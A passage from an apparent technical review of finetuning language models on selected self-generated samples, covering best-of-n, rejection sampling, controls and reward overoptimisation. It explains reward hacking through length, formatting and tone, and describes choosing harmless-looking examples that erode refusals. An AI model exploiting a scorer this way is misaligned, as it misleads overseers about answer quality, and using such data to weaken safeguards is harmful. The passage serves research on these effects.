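Raising the probability of one completion lowers that of the others, and the model samples each completion just often enough for these effects to balance. A scoring rule upsets this balance by weighting completions unequally.

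Sampling settings can also affect the outcome. Developers often change the temperature or exclude the least likely words, which makes the training samples differ systematically from the model's own distribution even when no score is used to select them.

The number of samples also matters, because the directions in which they push the model cancel only on average. Suppose a model gives either of two answers to a prompt with equal probability. A single sample contains only one of them, so training on it pushes the model towards that answer. Over thousands of prompts these pushes largely cancel, but a model trained several times on a small set can memorise the answers that happened to be sampled.

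The balance holds for each prompt separately, so in the ideal case the choice of prompts makes no difference. But in a real network all prompts share the same parameters, so any shift that remains after training on programming questions can alter the model's answers to medical questions or its refusals of dangerous requests. Researchers call it forgetting when a model loses an earlier ability this way, but it does not always happen. The 30-billion-parameter models that Zhang and colleagues trained only on competition problems kept broadly stable scores in mathematics and general coding.

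### Three procedures that share a name

Picking one of $n$ completions at random gives the same distribution as sampling a single completion. Zhang and colleagues sampled one program per problem, so their experiment counts as random selection. Sampling all $n$ is still useful for comparing a random run with a scored run, because both can then choose from the same candidates.

A single greedy completion is a different baseline from a random sample because greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. If a model starts 55% of its answers to a prompt with "Yes" and 45% with "No", random samples preserve those proportions, while greedy decoding always starts with "Yes". A model that imitated greedy completions perfectly would give one fixed answer to each prompt. Comparing best-of-n with greedy completions therefore mixes the effect of the score with the effect of losing this variety.

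"Random selection" can also mean taking a random subset of an existing dataset, in which each prompt already has its answer. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested methods that score training examples without help from a stronger model. They used two large pools, OpenHermes 2.5, with over a million examples from 16 sources, and about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. Nearly all the methods struggled to beat a random subset by a significant margin, although they had done well on the smaller datasets they were designed for. Xia and colleagues concluded that variety matters more than quality in large mixed pools. They studied the choice among prompts and sources, so their finding doesn't show whether a developer should score several samples for one prompt.

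Later work has found selection methods that beat random subsets, at least for reasoning data. In *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) score a solution by adding up the model's uncertainty at the 0.5% of tokens where it is most uncertain. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a random fifth of a collection of long mathematical solutions, it averaged 23.9% on seven mathematics tests. Training on the highest-scoring fifth gave 31.3%, close to the 31.8% from the full collection.

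Simply taking the longest fifth gave 29.1%, though, achieving about 70% of the improvement over random. Longer solutions also give the model more text to train on, so part of the advantage may come from the extra training.

### Training on unscored samples

For their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues collected about 10,000 programming problems and sampled one program per problem from each of six models. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and did not run the programs. After finetuning, all six models improved on LiveCodeBench v6, by 2.1 to 12.9 percentage points. Given five attempts per problem, Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved 71.6% of the problems, up from 53.5%, so training had done more than make it repeat its most common answer.

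The researchers trace the gain to the sampling settings. A temperature of $T$ raises each next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results, so a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. Truncation then removes unlikely tokens. Top-k truncation keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

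At a point in a program where only one token makes sense, the model might give that token a probability of 92% and spread the remaining 8% over dozens of wrong ones. Truncation with a top-p value of 0.9 removes all the wrong ones. At a point where the program could continue in four good ways, each with a probability of 24%, all four survive because three of them add up to only 72%. Training on such samples makes the model more precise where only one token makes sense, while still letting it explore where several would work.

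Zhang and colleagues express this by splitting the loss at each position into three terms, plus a constant:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log K_\theta(S) + (1-T)\,H_{1/T}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid S)\big) + T\cdot\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p_{\theta,T}(\cdot \mid S)\big) + \text{const}.$$

Here $S$ is the set of tokens kept after truncation, $K_\theta(S)$ is the total probability the model gives them, and $q$ is the distribution of the training samples. $H_{1/T}$ is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, and $p_{\theta,T}$ is the model's distribution at temperature $T$.

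The first term moves probability onto the surviving tokens. The entropy term flattens the distribution among them if $T$ is above 1 and sharpens it if $T$ is below 1. The KL term keeps the model close to the original. In the ideal case, where $T = 1$ and there is no truncation, the first two terms vanish and the KL term is smallest when the model does not change.

Changing the temperature alone should achieve nothing that a different setting at answering time could not. Suppose a model perfectly imitates untruncated samples drawn at temperature $T_{\text{train}}$ and then answers questions at $T_{\text{eval}}$. Its next-token probabilities are proportional to

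$$p^{\,1/(T_{\text{train}}\,T_{\text{eval}})},$$

which are exactly those of the original model at a temperature of $T_{\text{train}} \times T_{\text{eval}}$. In Zhang and colleagues' runs without truncation, a curve fitted to this product accounted for 75% of the variation in success rates and peaked near 1.2.

Adjusting the original model's temperature alone had little effect on its success rate, which stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% across the temperatures Zhang and colleagues tried. The trained model reached 55.3%, 11.8 points above the best of these results. They argue that training can change the model's behavior differently in each context, while a decoding setting applies the same rule in all of them.

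They also trained on very bad data. At a training temperature of 2.0 without truncation, about 62% of the samples contained no usable code, and some turned into multilingual gibberish partway through. The model trained on them still reached 48.1%. Correct programs can't explain most of that gain. By the product rule, a model that imitated these samples perfectly would do no better than the original model at twice the answering temperature with the same truncation. So either the original model would also do well at such high temperatures, or the gain depends on imperfect imitation.

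Training on unscored samples does not always help. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own solutions to coding questions from the OpenThoughts collection. Without filtering, this training lowered the model's scores on both LiveCodeBench v5 and v6. They then had the model repeatedly check its solutions for correctness, factual accuracy and whether the question could be inferred from the solution. Training only on solutions that passed every check improved the v5 score by up to 4.2 points and the v6 score by up to 6.7.

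The temperature may explain part of the disagreement. Lee and Liang sampled at 0.8, which sharpens the model's output distribution, while Zhang and colleagues found their best results with a product above 1. The models and questions also differed, so this is a guess.

Lee and Liang's comparison also doesn't isolate the value of choosing better answers, because the filtered and unfiltered runs differ in the amount of data and the mix of questions as well as in the quality of the solutions. Their filter reduces the number of training solutions and removes every question that has no passing solution. They report that strict checking left too few solutions when they had sampled only a few per question.

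### Random draws among correct answers

Li and colleagues come closer to a matched comparison. They sampled 32 solutions per mathematics problem from a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model and discarded the incorrect ones. They then kept two, four or eight of the correct ones, choosing at random, by length or by their uncertainty score. The table shows the average success rate, in per cent, on seven mathematics tests after finetuning.

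| Kept per problem | Random | Longest | Lowest uncertainty score | Highest uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 27.3 | 30.1 |
| 4 | 28.6 | 28.8 | 27.6 | 30.2 |
| 8 | 29.3 | 29.5 | 28.0 | 30.1 |

The highest-scoring solutions beat random ones by 0.8 to 1.6 points. This small margin reflects only what the uncertainty score adds after a correctness check. The results for the longest solutions may also be unreliable, because the figures for two and four kept solutions are identical on all seven tests, and separate training runs would be unlikely to produce that.

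The results of random selection depend on the pool of samples. When Li and colleagues pooled the correct solutions to all problems and drew the same total number from the pool, the average for the smallest training set fell from 28.9% to 26.3%. Pooling overrepresents easy problems, as does keeping every passing answer.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Finetuning can make a model more willing to help with dangerous requests even if the training data contains nothing dangerous. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured this on 150 finetuned checkpoints. They trained a Llama model with one billion parameters and a Mistral model with seven billion on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing questions about safety. They then tested each checkpoint on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench.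 Both models fulfilled a substantially larger share of these requests after finetuning on either dataset.

Fraser and colleagues describe the two models as instruction-tuned, but they link to versions without the "Instruct" label that the developers use for such models. If they trained those versions, some of the rise may have come from the models learning to follow instructions of any kind.

In another test, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written itself. Finetuning on these did far less damage than finetuning on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, the model became safer after one pass through the data but ended slightly less safe than it had started. Unfamiliar text therefore seems to do more harm than the process of finetuning. This makes a run on someone else's answers a poor substitute for a random-selection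 control, because it overstates the harm of training a model on its own outputs.

The choice of harmless examples also matters. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which He and colleagues looked for harmless examples that would push a model's parameters in the same direction as harmful ones. Finetuning on 100 such examples raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Many of the damaging examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics questions. A scoring rule that happens to favour such examples might weaken refusals without selecting anything a content filter would catch.

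Reddy and colleagues used the same idea to make training data safer. They started with Tulu 3, a post-training dataset of 939,343 examples, and removed the fifth that pointed most strongly towards unsafe answers. Models trained on the remainder were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack that searches for text to make a model comply.

### How much of a difference is noise?

Fraser and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines chance events such as the order of the data. In the most extreme case, the Llama model after four passes through Dolly, the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, so two developers with the same data and settings could have reported results nine percentage points apart.

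Differences between scoring rules are hard to see through this much noise. The range of five normally distributed values averages 2.3 standard deviations, so a nine-point range suggests a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 3.9 points. The difference between two rules, each averaged over $m$ training runs, then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}.$$

This is 5.5 points with one run per rule and 2.5 with five. Having an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 27 runs per rule. This is the worst case in the study, and most comparisons should need fewer. Still, a three-point difference in safety between a single pair of runs is weak evidence of which scoring rule is safer.

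The same model can refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. Testing each finished model several times removes some of this noise and takes little compute, but it doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

### A matched control

A fair random control starts from the same checkpoint and uses the same prompts, candidate pool and training settings as the scored run. The developer picks one candidate per prompt at random, with a new draw for each seed so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky set of answers. If the scoring rule drops some prompts, the control must drop them too, because otherwise a difference between the runs could come from the choice of prompts as well as the choice of answers.

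Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, hold most of these things constant. They compare two equal-sized selections of correct solutions from the same pool, one with varied lines of reasoning and one with similar lines. The models then go through the same finetuning and reinforcement learning. On types of puzzle absent from the finetuning data, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on the varied selection solved 16.9 percentage points more of the problems within eight attempts than one trained on the similar selection. But the similar selection was deliberately repetitive, so this figure overstates the gain over random selection. The result also comes from single runs. In a separate comparison on three public datasets, their method beat random selection.

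Two runs with the same number of examples can train on different numbers of tokens. Suppose the top-scoring answers to 10,000 prompts average 400 tokens and random ones average 320. The scored run then trains on 4 million tokens per pass and the control on 3.2 million. Training the control for 1.25 passes equalizes the totals but repeats some examples. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) faced a larger gap because they filtered examples of tool use down to about a quarter of the original tokens. They approximately matched the total number of tokens seen in training, and their filtered set still beat a matched random selection.

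Even when the totals match, the individual answers in the scored run are still longer. A second control can match these individual lengths. For each prompt, the developer generates extra completions and keeps the first whose length is within, say, 10% of the selected answer's, without looking at its score. Choosing from the rejected candidates would take less compute but would bias the comparison, because those candidates scored lower than the selected answer and tend to score below average for their length.

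Suppose the success rate on a test is 40% for the original model, 46% for the random run, 48% for the length-matched run and 50% for the best-of-n run, each averaged over enough seeds. The best-of-n run gains ten points over the original model, six of which come from training on the model's own samples. Scoring adds the other four, and the length of the selected answers accounts for two of those.

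## How much does a single reward model improve helpfulness?

*Crowd Comparative Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing training answers from one pool of candidates. Choosing by score instead of at random raised one model's result on a helpfulness test by seven percentage points, but made no difference to the same model on a smaller set of prompts. The scorer was a language model prompted to act as a judge, not a trained reward model, but it likewise picked one answer per prompt.

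### Top-scored against random answers

The pool held four answers to each prompt, written by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. One selection rule kept a random answer. Another had GPT-4o compare the answers in pairs and kept the one with the most wins. Under a third rule, GPT-4o read comparisons of each answer in a pair with the other answers to the prompt before choosing between the two. On five tests of judging, 16 such comparisons raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 73.6% to 80.3%.

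Zhang and colleagues then finetuned two base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They tested the finetuned models on MT-Bench, which scores answers in a conversation out of ten, and on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to one from GPT-4.

| Model and number of prompts | Test | Random | Judge | Judge with extra comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
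| Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 | MT-Bench | 4.33 | 4.28 | 4.53 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 2.89 / 3.29 | 2.91 / 3.29 | 3.02 / 3.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 10,000 | MT-Bench | 7.51 | 7.56 | 7.63 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 12.81 / 12.45 | 19.92 / 17.17 | 22.23 / 19.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 1,000 | MT-Bench | 8.06 | 7.91 | 8.63 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 14.52 / 9.40 | 14.40 / 9.44 | 14.86 / 9.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 10,000 | MT-Bench | 8.36 | 8.46 | 8.41 |
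| | AlpacaEval 2 | 21.39 / 13.68 | 22.71 / 16.44 | 23.78 / 17.56 |

The paper doesn't label its two AlpacaEval 2 figures, but the test normally reports one win rate corrected for answer length and one uncorrected. If these are the two figures, answer length can't explain the whole gain on 10,000 prompts, because the corrected rate also rises.

With 1,000 prompts, selection by the ordinary reward model did no better than random selection, possibly because the model received so little training. Training used a batch size of 128 and three passes over the data, which gives about 23 updates for 1,000 examples and 234 for 10,000. The 1,000 and 10,000 prompts also came from different collections, so size may not be the cause.

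The better scorer usually produced the better model, which suggests that scorer quality matters. But the differences on MT-Bench are small, and none of the figures include a measure of variation between training runs.

It is also unclear whether a model trained on its own samples would gain as much. Here the judge chose among answers from four models other than the one being trained. If it often favoured the same model, the selected answers would be more uniform in style than the random ones, which alone might make them easier to learn from. GPT-4o also judged a pool that included its own answers, and Lambert notes that models such as GPT-4 tend to prefer long answers and answers like their own. Since language models usually score both tests as well, part of the gain may reflect preferences the judges share.

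### Llama 2's rounds

*Llama 2* (2023) is the best-known example of using a reward model to select a model's own samples. Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model, using only rejection-sampling finetuning up to the fourth. After that, it ran PPO on the finetuned checkpoint before sampling again.

By its third version, Llama 2's chat model scored higher than ChatGPT more than half the time on both helpfulness and safety, according to Meta's own reward models. Rejection sampling alone had achieved that, but only on this proxy measure. With GPT-4 as the judge, the advantage was smaller, though the latest version still won over 60% of the time. On a different set of about 4,000 prompts, human raters preferred the largest Llama 2 model's answer in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, which leaves 32.5% for ChatGPT. Llama 2 therefore won about 53% of the comparisons that had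 a winner.

These figures don't isolate the effect of selection. ChatGPT was a competitor, not the model Meta started from. Meta also trained each new version with more human preference data, a better reward model and more prompts, and it used a separate safety score alongside the helpfulness score.

Selection also weakened some abilities. Through the third version, the team chose training answers only from the previous version's samples. Overall performance kept improving, but the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems, for example. The team then added the best samples from all earlier rounds. They report considerable improvement but give no figures.

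Meta left the cause of the decline open, but the way the rounds worked may explain it. Each version started again from the base model, so the third could learn only from what the second had written. If the second rarely rhymed well, the candidates contained few good rhymes for any scoring rule to select. Including samples from earlier versions would add some good rhymes to the candidates.

Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples. Meta finetuned the smaller models on the selected samples, so they learned from a stronger model as well as from the selection. Meta did not measure how much each contributed.

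### Reward gains and lost abilities

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, another 2023 study, includes a comparison with the starting model. The "alignment tax" is the loss of existing abilities when developers train a model on human preferences. The researchers first finetuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on conversations, then ran ten rounds of the best-of-32 loop described earlier, using a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

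As the reward rose over the rounds, the model kept getting worse at translating French into English and at answering questions about a passage. Its results on common-sense questions improved at first and then fell.

The reward model's score rose in this experiment, but no human checked whether the answers had become more helpful. The losses were on tests with known answers or reference translations. The study had no random-selection run, so some of the loss could have come from ten rounds of training on the model's own text rather than from the scoring rule.

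The researchers tried several ways to prevent the losses. They stopped after two, four, six or eight rounds, penalised changes to the parameters, and restricted training to a small set of added parameters. These methods preserved more of the old abilities but gave up some of the reward. Averaging the parameters of the models before and after preference training did better than nearly all of them:

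$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

Mixing in text from the model's original training data, up to four times as much as the preference-training data, beat averaging on reading comprehension but not on translation or common sense. The added text was still only a tiny part of the original data, so it may have included few examples for many abilities.

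Recovering old abilities doesn't always reduce helpfulness. The researchers applied a version of averaging that uses different proportions for different layers to Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its reading-comprehension score rose from 37.47 to 38.93, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.10% to 9.32%. GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, so the win rate did not depend on the researchers' own reward model.

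### Compared with DPO and reinforcement learning

In the alignment-tax study, rejection-sampling finetuning consistently gave a better balance between reward and retained abilities than DPO. The researchers call the comparison unfair because DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs and never optimises the reward directly. Rejection sampling had an advantage because it selected its training data with the same kind of score later used to evaluate it.

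PPO was harder to run than rejection sampling. In more than 20 runs with a weak penalty on movement away from the starting model, it collapsed before reaching its best reward. The researchers trained it with three random seeds and kept the best model. For rejection sampling, they kept most of the published settings and tuned mainly the learning rate. Ease of use was an advantage in 2023, but it is weak evidence of which method produces the more helpful model when all of them work.

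Later evidence mostly concerns the other two methods, reinforcement learning and DPO. Lambert, reviewing the field in 2026, finds that several reports put reinforcement learning slightly ahead, including some that controlled the training data. He adds that the choice of data often matters far more than the choice of algorithm. These comparisons don't show where rejection-sampling finetuning ranks, since it could beat DPO and still lose to reinforcement learning.

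The mathematics shows a closer connection to reinforcement learning. As the section on random selection explained, the gradients from a model's own unselected samples cancel on average. At the first update, the average gradient from best-of-n samples can therefore be written as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_n}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(n F(y)^{n-1} - 1\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big].$$

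This is the step that a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm would take with $nF^{n-1}$ as its reward. With $n = 4$, an answer at the 90th percentile has a weight of $+1.9$ and one at the median has $-0.5$. On average, training already pushes the model away from mediocre answers, even though the finetuning data never includes them.

After that first step, rejection-sampling finetuning differs from PPO because it keeps training on answers from the model as it was at the start of the round. *Llama 2* notes that this difference shrinks when rejection sampling runs over several rounds.

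Rejection-sampling finetuning also lowers the probability of bad answers only indirectly, as an average effect over many samples. A method that trains on the rejected answers as well can lower their probability with less noise.

### Why training falls short of best-of-n

If a model gives the correct date of a battle in three of every ten attempts, and a reward model can recognise the correct date, best-of-10 will return it 97% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the ten attempts is right. Finetuning on selected answers to other questions won't teach the model this date. It may teach the model to answer clearly or check its reasoning, but if the finetuned model answers only once, it loses the benefit of comparing several answers to this question.

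A finetuned model has to produce the kind of answer the reward model would have scored highest, but in a single attempt and without the reward model. Some features of those answers, such as a clear structure, carry over easily to other prompts, but isolated facts do not.

The same reward model can measure the shortfall. Let $w$ be the rate at which the finetuned model's answers outscore those of the starting model on new prompts. Without ties, perfect imitation would give $n/(n+1)$, and no improvement would give one half. The share of the possible gain that training has captured is

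$$\frac{w - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\tfrac{n}{n+1} - \tfrac{1}{2}}.$$

If a model trained on best-of-4 answers wins 65% of the time, it has captured half of the gain from best-of-4 selection. Because the win rate is still based on the reward model's scores, it measures how well the model imitates that selection rather than how helpful its answers are.

The training loss also contributes to the shortfall. It is based on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which penalises a model heavily for missing answers that selection would keep, but less for continuing to write answers that selection would reject.

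In the earlier example, a model gave the lowest-scoring type of answer 10% of the time, and best-of-4 reduced that to 0.01%. Suppose the finetuned model still gives it 10% of the time but otherwise matches the target. The supervised loss is then only 0.10 nats above its minimum. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_n)$, is 0.60 nats, because it averages over the model's own answers, including the low-scoring ones.

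### Training directly towards best-of-n

A method can therefore imitate best-of-n more strictly by minimising the reversed divergence. Inserting the best-of-n formula gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_n) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi) - (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\log F(y)] - \log n.$$

Training raises $\log F$, the logarithm of the share of original samples that the model's answer outscores, while keeping the model close to the starting model. Sessa and colleagues identified this reinforcement-learning problem, which here serves as the training objective. Their own method, BOND, combines both directions of the divergence so that the model doesn't miss good answers or keep producing many bad ones.

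The share $F$ has to be estimated, for example by drawing 16 answers from the starting model and counting how many score lower than the new one. If 12 score lower, the new answer gets $\log 0.75 = -0.29$. If none do, it would get $\log 0$, which is minus infinity, so the estimate of $F$ must stay above zero. Replacing a count of zero with one half, for instance, gives $\log(1/32) = -3.47$.

Another approach uses the worst of the $n$ samples as well as the best. For any answer, the best-of-n target changes the log-probability by $\log n + (n-1)\log F$. The average difference between the change for the best sample and the change for the worst is

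$$(n-1)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n-1}\right).$$

For $n = 4$ this gap is 5.5 nats. A loss that aims for this figure sets how far apart the model should push the two answers. The standard DPO loss has no such target, because it keeps falling as the gap widens.

Both approaches can bring a single answer from the trained model closer to a best-of-n answer. But the trained model also learns the reward model's mistakes, so imitating best-of-n more closely improves helpfulness only to the extent that the reward model's score reflects helpfulness.

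### Samples, temperature and rounds

Drawing more samples raises the highest reward score, with diminishing returns, while the median stays flat. *Llama 2* plots both for 1 to 100 samples, and Meta's team treats the gap between them as the potential gain from finetuning. The actual gain will be smaller if the finetuned model imitates the best samples imperfectly, and the plot shows reward scores, not human ratings.

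If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of four completions scores on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 scores 1.77 above, and the best of 64 scores 2.34 above. Going from 4 to 16 completions adds 0.74 standard deviations, while going from 16 to 64 adds only 0.58 and takes four times as many extra completions. Lambert warns that extra completions help only if the reward model can tell good answers from bad ones.

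A developer can also keep more than one answer from a large pool. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) describes a system that suggests queries to users of a conversational assistant. It generates 50 suggestions for each context, ranks them with a reward model, removes duplicates and trains on the top three. Ignoring the effect of removing duplicates, the best of 50 is on average at the 98th percentile, and the top three together average the 96th. Keeping the top three is about as selective as keeping the best of 24 or 25, but it provides three training examples per context.

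Temperature affects both the average quality of the samples and how much they vary. Under the same normal approximation, the expected best score is

$$\mu + c_n\,\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean score, $\sigma$ its standard deviation, and $c_n$ the number of standard deviations just described. A higher temperature usually lowers $\mu$ and raises $\sigma$. It pays off when $c_n$ times the rise in $\sigma$ exceeds the fall in $\mu$. Since $c_n$ grows from 1.42 with eight samples to 2.07 with 32, larger pools favour higher temperatures. Because the best temperature shifts during training, *Llama 2* recommends adjusting it between rounds.

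Repeated rounds use samples more efficiently than one large draw from the starting model, as theory predicts and the alignment-tax study found in practice. The reward eventually levels off, within 10 to 18 rounds in Dong and colleagues' experiments. Other abilities can peak sooner, so a developer who watches only the reward may stop too late. In the alignment-tax study, common-sense performance began to fall before the end of the ten rounds.

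The plateau occurs partly because the candidates become harder to tell apart. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs in which they called one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs in which the difference was negligible or they were unsure. Once selection has removed the obviously weak answers, the reward model often has to choose between similar ones, and it picks the better one only slightly more than half the time. More selection can then favour answers it wrongly scores highly and make the model's answers worse. As training went on, Meta's team collected new preference data on answers from the latest model and used it to update the reward model, which kept the reward model's training data similar to the answers it had to compare.

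## When does stronger selection make answers worse?

The highest-scoring of $n$ completions scores well partly because it is good and partly because the scorer has overrated it. Drawing more completions produces better answers but also larger scoring errors. If these errors come to affect the choice more than quality does, stronger selection makes the chosen answers worse while their proxy scores keep rising. This is called overoptimisation. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

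### How much of a winning score is error

Suppose that a completion's score $s$ is its true quality $q$ plus an independent error $e$ that averages zero. If both follow a normal distribution, then, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show, a completion with score $s$ has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[q] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[s]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

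When quality and scoring error vary equally, half of the top-scoring completion's lead over the average is error. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the top-scoring of 16 completions scores 2.50 above the average, but its quality is only 1.25 above. For 64 completions, the figures are 3.31 and 1.66. The share of error is the same at every $n$, so selecting from more completions still improves quality.

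Rare, large scoring errors behave differently. A scorer might measure quality perfectly, except that 1% of completions contain something that earns them an extremely high score. These completions are of average quality, but one of them is selected whenever the draw includes any.

| $n$ | Chance that a flawed completion wins | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.99 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.50 |
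| 64 | 47% | 1.23 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.22 |

Quality is again measured in standard deviations above the model's average. As selection gets stronger, quality rises at first, because the scorer is correct on 99% of completions, and then falls almost to where it started.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

These examples differ in the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

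Suppose half of a model's completions are good, with quality 1, and half are mediocre, with quality 0, and the score is quality plus some error. A good completion scores 10 if its error is 9, and a mediocre one if its error is 10. A score of 10 therefore favours the good completion only to the extent that an error of 9 is more common than an error of 10.

| Error distribution | Odds that a score of 10 belongs to a good completion | Odds at a score of 100 |
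|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 13,000 to 1 | astronomically high |
| Laplace (exponential tails), scale 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Heavy-tailed, density falling as $1/e^4$ | 1.5 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the general result in *Whether or Where?* for cases where true quality has an upper limit and the scoring errors are independent of it. As selection gets stronger, the average quality of the highest-scoring answer climbs towards the best the model can produce if the errors are normal. With Laplace errors, it levels off part of the way up. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average of an unselected sample, because an extreme score no longer indicates anything about quality.

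Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, looked for signs of heavy-tailed errors in two open reward models. They scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, and the best they found scored only about 1.9 points above the average. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove it, and both reward models are now old.

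Kwa and colleagues mainly studied reinforcement learning. They prove that, if scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the original model, by giving extremely high-scoring completions a tiny extra probability. The policy's true quality may not improve at all. Best-of-n cannot exploit the tail with so little divergence, because it makes no completion more than $n$ times as common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. But best-of-n can still lose everything it gained, as the 1% example shows.

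### When the error depends on the answer

The reassuring result for normal errors holds only if the errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. If the errors depend on quality, selection can do worse than a random draw even when no error is heavy-tailed.

Stronger selection can make answers worse when the scorer is less consistent about bad answers than about good ones. For example, some wrong proofs might look plainly wrong and others brilliant, while correct proofs all look competent. Suppose correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers score 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A correct answer then outscores an incorrect one 67% of the time. With two of each, the best correct answer scores 1.6 on average and the best incorrect one 1.1. With eight of each, the averages are 2.4 and 2.8, and with 32 of each,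 3.1 and 4.1. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from these larger pools therefore tends to select an incorrect one.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes best-of-n as a competition between the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers, and derives this effect for normal scores. Gui and colleagues prove a version for quality on a continuous scale: as $n$ grows, the selected answer comes from whichever level of quality has the most variable scores. In one of their simulations, the selected answers got worse as $n$ grew even though the scorer ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly.

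#### Length and formatting

Length is the most familiar example of an error that depends on the answer. Annotators often prefer longer answers because they contain more information, so a reward model can learn that longer is better. Gao and colleagues point out that this pattern may hold throughout the reward model's training data but fail for answers longer than any in that data. In other experiments, they had seen trained models write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

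Suppose a model's answers to a question average 300 words, with a standard deviation of 100, and readers prefer 400. If the scorer rewards only length, the selected answers average 403 words at $n = 4$, 477 at $n = 16$ and 534 at $n = 64$. Best-of-4 comes close to the preferred length by luck, while best-of-64 overshoots it by 134 words, more than the 100 words by which the unselected answers fell short.

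In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list formatting, politeness and an authoritative tone, along with length, as features that reward hacking can exploit. They argue that such features remain in the score when a complex judgement is reduced to a single number, because they are easy to measure and usually accompany good answers. A model can also add headings or a confident tone more easily than it can reason better. Replacing human annotators with an AI judge changes the biases but doesn't remove them.

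Correcting only for length may not prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and similar methods, which need no separate reward model. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but it did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length than larger ones.

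### Gao's experiment

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges is expensive because detecting small changes in quality takes many judgements. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the judges with a reward model of six billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of completions, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. Finally, they selected completions with a proxy and scored the selected completions with the gold model.

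As $n$ grew, the gold score rose and then fell. Its gain over the original model followed the curve

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

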